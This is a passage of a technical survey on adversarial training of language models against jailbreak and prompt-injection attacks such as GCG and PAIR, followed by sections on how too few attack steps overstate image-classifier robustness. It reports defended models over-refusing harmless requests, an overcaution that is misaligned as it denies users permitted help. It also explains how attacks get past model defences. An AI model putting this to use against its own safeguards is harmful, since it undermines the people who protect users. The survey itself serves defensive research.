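Training against embedding attacks clearly protected the models from GCG, even though GCG changes text and embedding attacks don't. The embedding attacks were necessary for this protection. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the CAPO loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. Protection against PAIR was much less consistent, and CAT gave Mistral and Phi-3-mini little or none.

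The losses in usefulness are easy to miss with multiple-choice tests. With CAT, Zephyr's accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, fell only from 60.3% to 56.7%, but its MT-Bench score fell by almost a quarter. MMLU tests usually leave out the chat format people use. With that format, the CAT model refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU questions, and the R2D2 model refused 308. The R2D2 model would also refuse "Tell me a story" but answer a politer version, apparently because it had learned to react to the commanding style of its harmful training prompts.

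Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, found larger drops in how often a model's answers beat those of an older model. CAT lowered GCG's success rate on Mistral from 74.6% to 7.4%, but it also lowered Mistral's win rate from 91% to 16%. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 71.2% to 20.6%, while the win rate fell only from 91% to 77%.

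### What takes the place of distortion?

In an embedding attack, ε limits the change as it does for images, but a small ε does not mean a small change in wording. Each token has a single embedding, so valid text occupies isolated points in the embedding space. Suppose two tokens have embeddings of length 1 at right angles to each other. A change of 0.05 covers less than 4% of the distance between them, which is about 1.41. Replacing the changed embedding with the nearest token would restore the original text, much as rounding can erase a small change to an image. Dékány and colleagues note that perturbed embeddings generally match no tokens.

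Text attacks need other measures of size, such as the number of tokens GCG adds. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on added strings of one length protects against quadratically longer strings. Neither ε nor a token count is very useful for measuring paraphrases, which can replace every word and keep the meaning.

It is therefore not obvious why small embedding changes should protect against text attacks. Fu and Wang offer an explanation based on a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. They prove an upper bound on its error when an attacker changes some of those examples. The main term of the bound is proportional to

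(σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

where the σ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. If these stay the same, training with a larger ε lowers the bound. But training also changes the embedding matrix, and a lower bound on paper does not guarantee a lower error, so the result makes the protection plausible rather than fully explaining it.

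Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four data points, all versions of Gemma. The correlation also leaves out PAIR, the attack against which protection was weakest.

### Starting from a paraphrase

Dékány and colleagues' method, MixAT, combines text and embedding attacks. For about half the training batches, it replaces the harmful requests with another language model's paraphrases, then uses gradient steps to perturb the paraphrases' embeddings. The paraphrases change the wording substantially, and the gradient steps search for weaknesses near the new wording.

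They tested several training methods on Zephyr with seven kinds of harmful prompt. In the table below, "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one of the seven kinds succeeded. The last column is the share of harmless requests that the model answered, out of 250 designed to detect excessive refusal.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Paraphrases | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
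|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 42.5% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 2.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Against an attacker who can try every attack, CAT protected against only 30% of harmful requests. It did worse on larger models, with 7.5% on Qwen2.5-14B and 17.5% on Qwen2.5-32B. MixAT protected against 85% and 92.5% on the same two models, but after MixAT training, both models answered fewer than half of the harmless requests. Some of MixAT's robustness on large models may therefore come from the models refusing too much.

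The PAIR results conflict with those of Xhonneux and colleagues, who found a success rate of 60% against R2D2 (40% in their text) and 10% against CAT. For the released models, Dékány and colleagues found 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. A single PAIR result is weak evidence for ranking two defences, because it comes from 40 requests and the attack depends on another language model.

MixAT took 8 A100-hours, less than CAT, but only because it made 300 weight updates instead of 760. Each update took about 50% longer than CAT's. Adding GCG to 10% of the training mix made the run nearly eight times as long, so even a small share of slow attacks can take up most of the training time.

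Attacks need to be updated as the model changes during training. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated all the attacks in advance, against the original model, the share of requests for which some attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B.

### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs activations, the numbers that a model passes from one layer to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a typical version, which perturbs the embeddings and the activations at layers 8, 16 and 24. Each attack takes 16 PGD steps and limits the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation to 6. Training lasts 500 steps.

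This method also avoids searching over text, and in Dékány and colleagues' cost estimates it was the cheapest on Zephyr, at about $8. Its results were harder to control. One version answered 93.2% of the harmless requests, but for 97.5% of the harmful ones, at least one attack succeeded. Another version reduced that rate to 52.5%, but its accuracy on easy science questions fell from 81.0% to 31.7%. A released Llama 3 model trained this way did better, with an attack success rate of 40%, but Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce it with the public code.

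*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the limited protection to the narrow range of harmful behaviour in training, and proposes perturbations that produce more varied harmful answers. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) instead removes the activation features associated with refusal, to imitate the effect of many jailbreaks. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation further by attacking a smaller substitute model and training only a small set of added parameters, but its experiments cover classifiers, not models that write free text.

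### Does more training compute keep up with attackers?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness grows with training compute. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, then trained them in rounds. Each round added 200 GCG examples, made against the current model, to a pool used for training. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

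Attackers still gained an advantage when both sides used more compute. On the spam task, doubling the training compute increased the compute an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate, but by less than a factor of two. Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given robustness but more compute in total. Attacking them also took more compute relative to training, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage if that trend continued.

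The training also protected models against BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds text at the end. When GCG inserted its text near the end instead, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. No model reliably resisted text inserted at the beginning. Howe and colleagues suggest that latent attacks could help defenders because they need less compute than GCG, but they did not test this. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which also measures robustness by the compute an attacker needs, found that the benefit of a larger model depends on the attack.

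### When a text search is worth the computation

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) wanted to protect models against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or website that the model reads. They found embedding attacks faster but ineffective in training, so they used a text search instead. For each training example, one language model proposes injections and another scores how well they work, over 30 rounds of eight candidates. That makes about 4.6 million candidates for about 19,000 examples. Running them in parallel kept the training of Llama 3.1 8B to 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours.

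The protection extended to three stronger attacks that were not part of training. These succeeded 10.5% of the time on average, compared with 89.6% against the best earlier defence of this kind, which trained on fixed, simple injections. Average scores on six usefulness tests did not fall. Part of the improvement comes from a new loss that, like CAPO's, compares the model's behaviour under attack with the original model's behaviour on clean input. The text search alone reduced success rates by factors of 1.5 to 14.5. All three attacks work without access to the model's weights, so they test the defence less severely than a white-box attack would.

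Chen and colleagues also saved the injections and used them to train Qwen3.6-27B, a model more than three times as large, in 56 GPU-hours. The three attacks then succeeded 9.2% of the time on average, down from 92.6% with the earlier defence. Training on stored attacks worked much better here than in Dékány and colleagues' test, possibly because the search had run against a model that was already becoming robust. One compute-intensive search can therefore supply training examples for several models.

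## How too few attack steps overstate robustness

Researchers judge every defence described so far by attacking it, but an attack can miss weaknesses. Suppose the nearest adversarial example to an image is at distance d*. An attack finds one at some distance d ≥ d*, or finds none, in which case d counts as infinite. Measured robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images with d above ε. Using d in place of the unknown d* can raise that share but never lower it, so a short or badly tuned attack makes a network look safer than it is. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that a better attack may easily fool a network that passed such a test.

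### Adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* proposed a defence (ALP) that adds a term to the loss used in adversarial training:

λ · (distance between the logits for x and the logits for x + δ)

The term pushes the network to produce similar scores for an image and its attacked version, not just the same label. On ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, the paper reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 3.9% for PGD training without the term.

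All the attacks in that test were targeted, meaning each was aimed at one particular wrong label. Each took at most ten steps of at most 2/255, so it could move a pixel value by no more than 20/255. The permitted range is 32/255 wide, so an attack from a random starting point could not always reach the far end.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet network released with the ALP code. Raising the number of attack steps from the code's default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran their own PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps, or until it converged, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The network gave the attacker's chosen label for 98.6% of the images and another wrong label for 0.8%. When the attack aimed for any wrong label instead of a chosen one, accuracy was 0.1%.

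The loss surface around the images helps explain the difference. Engstrom and colleagues found that ALP sometimes made this surface lower and bumpier close to the original image. PGD needed more steps against the ALP network than against an undefended one, but with perturbations of up to 16/255, the accuracy of both networks fell to nearly 0%.

The ALP team acknowledged this result but replied that the figures in their paper came from other networks, which they had not released. The 27.9% and the 0.6% may therefore describe different networks. The drop between 20 and 100 steps doesn't have this problem, because both runs attacked the same network.

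Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, provide a fuller comparison on Tiny ImageNet. They attacked another released ALP network and several that they had trained themselves, again with targeted attacks at 16/255:

| Network | 10 steps of 2/255 | 400 steps of 4/255 | 400 steps of 4/255, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
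| Released ALP network | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| PGD-trained | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

With ten steps, the ALP network looks six points more robust than the PGD-trained one, but under the strongest attack the PGD-trained network is more than four times as accurate as the ALP network. The networks are not closely matched, since the ALP network was first trained on the full ImageNet dataset and had much higher accuracy on unattacked images (72.0% against 41.2%). Still, anyone choosing between them based on the ten-step results would have picked the less robust one.

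ALP appeared to help in some settings. On CIFAR-10, an ALP network kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for the best network trained without ALP. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether such gains were real or came from a loss surface that is harder to attack.

### Twenty steps and a hundred on the same networks

The boundary-projection (BP) experiments by Zhang and colleagues show the effect of step count more directly, because they ran each attack for both 20 and 100 steps on the same networks. These are the results of the DDN attack on their four MNIST networks:

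| Network | Success, 20 steps | Mean distortion | Within 2 | Success, 100 steps | Mean distortion | Within 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82% | 1.40 | 70% | 100% | 1.41 | 87% |
| FGSM-trained | 51% | 1.28 | 44% | 100% | 1.60 | 72% |
| DDN-trained | 29% | 1.68 | 20% | 100% | 2.38 | 32% |
| BP-trained | 36% | 1.65 | 24% | 100% | 2.81 | 27% |

On the DDN-trained network, 71% of the images seem to resist the attack at 20 steps, and none do at 100. Most of this difference probably arises because DDN's radius can grow to only 2.65 in 20 steps. The radius passes 2.38, the mean distortion of the 100-step attack, at the 18th step, so only the last three points DDN tries are far enough away for an image that needs that much distortion.

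The mean distortions also fit this explanation. If the longer attack did no worse on the 29% of images that the shorter one broke, the other 71% must have needed a distortion of about 2.67 on average, just beyond the limit. But limited reach doesn't explain every failure. The longer attack found adversarial examples within a distance of 2 for 32% of the images, so on at least 3% of all images the shorter attack missed one within its reach, as it also did on the undefended network.

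The mean distances leave out failures, so the 20-step attack's mean covers only the easiest 29% of the images. This makes it look better than the 100-step attack, at 1.68 against 2.38. If failures are counted as infinite distances, the 20-step attack's median is infinite, while the 100-step attack's is finite.

Using too few attack steps also changes how the defences rank. At 20 steps, DDN's success rate within a distance of 2 is 20% on the DDN-trained network and 24% on the BP-trained one, so the DDN-trained network looks slightly more robust. At 100 steps, the rates are 32% and 27%, and the BP-trained network looks more robust. By mean distortion at 20 steps, the FGSM-trained network even looks weaker than the undefended one.

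The same short attack was adequate on the DDN-trained CIFAR-10 network. Within a distance of 0.7, DDN succeeded on 54% of the images with 20 steps and 55% with 100. The extra steps probably added little because DDN's starting radius was already close to the typical distance.

Even 1,000 steps can be too few. In tests by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues on the provably robust MNIST network, FMN succeeded on 68% of the images with 100 steps and 89% with 1,000. ALMA and SuperDeepFool succeeded on every image, so adversarial examples did exist for the ones FMN missed.

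An attack with unsuitable settings can also fail despite a large computation budget. Carlini–Wagner used 90,000 gradient computations per image on this network and succeeded on only 4.6% of images. A minimum-distortion attack has no limit on distance, so in principle it can always succeed, if necessary by turning the image into one from another class. Any success rate below 100% is therefore a failure of the attack and not evidence of robustness.

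### How AutoAttack standardises the test

AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks used to measure many of the robust accuracies above, is meant to make evaluations depend less on such choices. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attribute many overestimates of robustness to PGD's fixed step size, the cross-entropy loss and a lack of variety among the attacks.

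APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, starts with steps of length 2ε, enough to carry a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. APGD then checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step length in either of two cases:

- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last check, and APGD did not halve the step length then.

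After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. At ε = 8/255, eight halvings would reduce the step size from 16/255 to about 0.06/255.

The check points scale with the budget, so a longer run also spends longer exploring with large steps. Its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher, so stopping a 100-step run at step 20 is not the same as doing a 20-step run. In tests by Croce and Hein, the loss of PGD with a fixed step size tended to level off at a lower value for every step size they tried, even over 1,000 iterations. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

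APGD runs with two losses. One is cross-entropy and the other is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

−(Z_y − max_{i≠y} Z_i) / (Z_(1) − Z_(3))

Here Z_(1) and Z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the others have 8 and 5, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the loss, so DLR avoids the vanishing gradients that very large logits cause with cross-entropy.

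The loss mattered more than the step schedule. Over 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, and with the same number of steps for every attack, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy and 54.0% under APGD with the same loss. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.5%.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it withstands all of them:

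- APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, for 100 steps towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
- The targeted form of FAB, for 100 steps towards each of the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, for up to 5,000 forward passes.

An image that withstands all of AutoAttack's attacks takes about 1,900 gradient computations and 5,000 further forward passes, or roughly 8,800 queries, compared with 40 for a 20-step PGD attack. The average is lower because AutoAttack skips images that one of its attacks has already broken. In ℓ2, Scionis and colleagues measured up to 7,566 queries per image at the standard radius. AutoAttack is therefore far too slow to use during training, but a finished network only needs to be tested once.

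Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that make no random choices when classifying. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. The exception's result was within 0.03 points of the published figure, and its original evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 PGD steps, or 36,000 gradient computations per image.

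For only a few networks, including one trained on MNIST, a mathematical proof limits how much an attack can overstate robustness. The MNIST network's published accuracy under attack was 96.4%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 93.96%. The proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so AutoAttack's result is at most 0.64 points too high.

AutoAttack also changes the comparison between several training methods from earlier sections. These results are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255:

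| Training | Previously reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random start | 46.1% | 45.9% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Free | 46.2% | 43.7% | 41.6% | 41.5% |
| MMA | 47.2% | 50.1% | 41.7% | 41.4% |

The four methods had seemed almost equally robust, with reported accuracies about one point apart. Under AutoAttack, PGD training leads MMA training by 2.6 points, and one-step training is ahead of free training. The 47.0% for PGD training is slightly higher than the 45.8% in the original paper. The ℓ2 accuracies for training on nearby examples fell less under AutoAttack. At a radius of 0.5, an MMA network fell from a reported 66.2% to 66.1%, and the DDN-trained network fell from a reported 67.6% to 66.4%.

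MMA's large drop in ℓ∞ robust accuracy came mainly from targeting particular classes. Five untargeted runs of APGD with the DLR loss (500 steps in total) left 50.3% robust accuracy, while the nine targeted runs (900 steps in total) left 41.7%. The extra 400 steps are unlikely to explain a gap of more than eight points.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists automatic convergence checks among its advantages, but APGD's checks only adjust the step length, and the run ends after 100 steps even if the loss is still rising. Scionis and colleagues point out that high accuracy under AutoAttack can mean a strong defence or a weak attack, and that AutoAttack provides no way to tell which. Their query-budgeted groups of attacks at least let the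 user add computation and see whether the result changes.

### A faster version with SuperDeepFool

When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced targeted APGD with SuperDeepFool in AutoAttack, the average number of gradient computations per image on their six CIFAR-10 networks fell from between 721 and 1,469 to between 432 and 715. They describe the two versions as about equally successful, but the faster version lowered robust accuracy by about four more points on two networks, to 62.5% instead of 66.4% on one and 63.4% instead of 67.6% on the other. At face value, the faster version is also the stronger attack. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that SuperDeepFool and targeted APGD disagreed on only a handful of 1,000 images, since four points would be about 40 images.

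Results from Croce and Hein also make such a large improvement unlikely. Judging by ordinary accuracy, their ℓ2 tests appear to include the same two networks, one DDN-trained and one MMA-trained. Each network's accuracy under three gradient attacks was about 66%, and the three results agreed to within 0.3 points. It would be surprising if all three attacks had missed the same 4% of images. A difference in the test images could explain the gap more easily.

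The replacement also removes the most dependable attack in the set. In tests by Croce and Hein, targeted APGD was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some network. The speed test covered only ℓ2, where the choice of loss makes little difference, so it is weak evidence about the ℓ∞ defences on which the other attacks failed badly.

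Adding SuperDeepFool as a fifth attack and running it first avoids these problems. This still saves time because SuperDeepFool quickly removes the images that are easy to attack. The saving grows with the radius, presumably because more images are easy to attack at a larger radius.

### When more steps do not help

Extra steps help an attack that is moving in a useful direction but has not yet arrived. They may do nothing if the gradients lead it to the wrong place. Logit squeezing, a relative of ALP that penalises large logits and needs no attack during training, shows both problems. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, Mosbach and colleagues measured these accuracies:

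| Network | 40 steps of 0.01 | 200 steps of about 0.2 | 200 steps of about 0.2, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| PGD-trained | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Using more and larger steps removed about half of logit squeezing's apparent robustness. Removing most of the rest took 10,000 random starts, or two million gradient computations per image. The loss surface had many local peaks, and for some images only a few starting points led to a high loss. A single attack run for longer from a bad starting point would probably have stayed on the same peak.

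In other cases, the problem is the loss function. Croce and Hein found that one CIFAR-10 defence had 89.5% accuracy under 100 steps of APGD with cross-entropy, but 0% under the targeted DLR version. On another defence, accuracy stayed at 32% or higher under the gradient attacks, and FAB didn't fool the network on any image. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy to 20.4%. An attack without gradients should not normally beat one that uses them, so a result like this suggests that the gradients are misleading.

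Networks that make random choices cause a different problem, because the gradient varies each time the attack computes it. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at the same point before each step when attacking these networks. Their attacks lowered one such network's accuracy from the reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

### Checking for convergence

The number of steps an attack needs varies so much across images and models that no fixed number is safe. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) found that PGD fooled an undefended ImageNet network in a median of three steps, but some images needed thousands. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that adding steps to a gradient attack made little difference against ordinary tabular models but a larger difference against large pretrained ones.

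A flat loss curve doesn't prove that an attack has converged. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The average loss levelled off before the attacks ended, and the loss curves were similar for two adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies at a radius of 0.2 were 8% and 68%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably measure robustness, and that the step at which each image is first misclassified distinguishes the networks more clearly.

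The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the published curves come from attacks at a radius of 0.1. At that radius, the two networks had nearly equal robust accuracies of 73% and 75%, so we would expect similar curves. Recording the step of first failure is still useful, because the average loss can look flat while a few images are moving toward the decision boundary, and these images show up only in the individual failures.

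When PGD uses a fixed step size, we can sometimes prove that more steps are useless. After the random start, each step depends only on the current point, so if the attack returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same loop forever. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* stops the attack when this happens, which often cuts the number of steps by a factor of ten without weakening the attack. The proof applies only to that run, so a different start or loss function may still succeed.

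A practical check combines these ideas:

1. Run the attack for 100 steps and record when each image first fails. If images are still failing in the last 20 steps, the run is too short.
2. Attack the surviving images again with five times as many steps and a new random start. Keep every success from both runs, since a longer run can do worse on individual images. If robust accuracy falls by more than half a point, increase the budget again.
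3. Change the step length, use a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, and aim at several wrong classes in turn. Then try an attack without gradients. If any of these breaks many more images, the problem is the direction of the attack and not its length.
4. Raise the radius until it allows any valid image. Accuracy should fall to zero. For a minimum-distortion attack, check instead that it succeeds on every image.

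The third step is necessary because an attack can stop improving while its results are still poor. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the iterated sign method did no better on ImageNet with 100 attack steps than with 20, so it would have passed the second step. Yet BP found far smaller changes.

A longer run that breaks no images proves less when the sample is small. If it breaks none of n surviving images, one can be about 95% confident that it would break fewer than 3/n of such images in general, or 0.6% when n is 500. Attacking 500 images for 500 steps takes 250,000 gradient computations, as many as five ordinary training passes through CIFAR-10.
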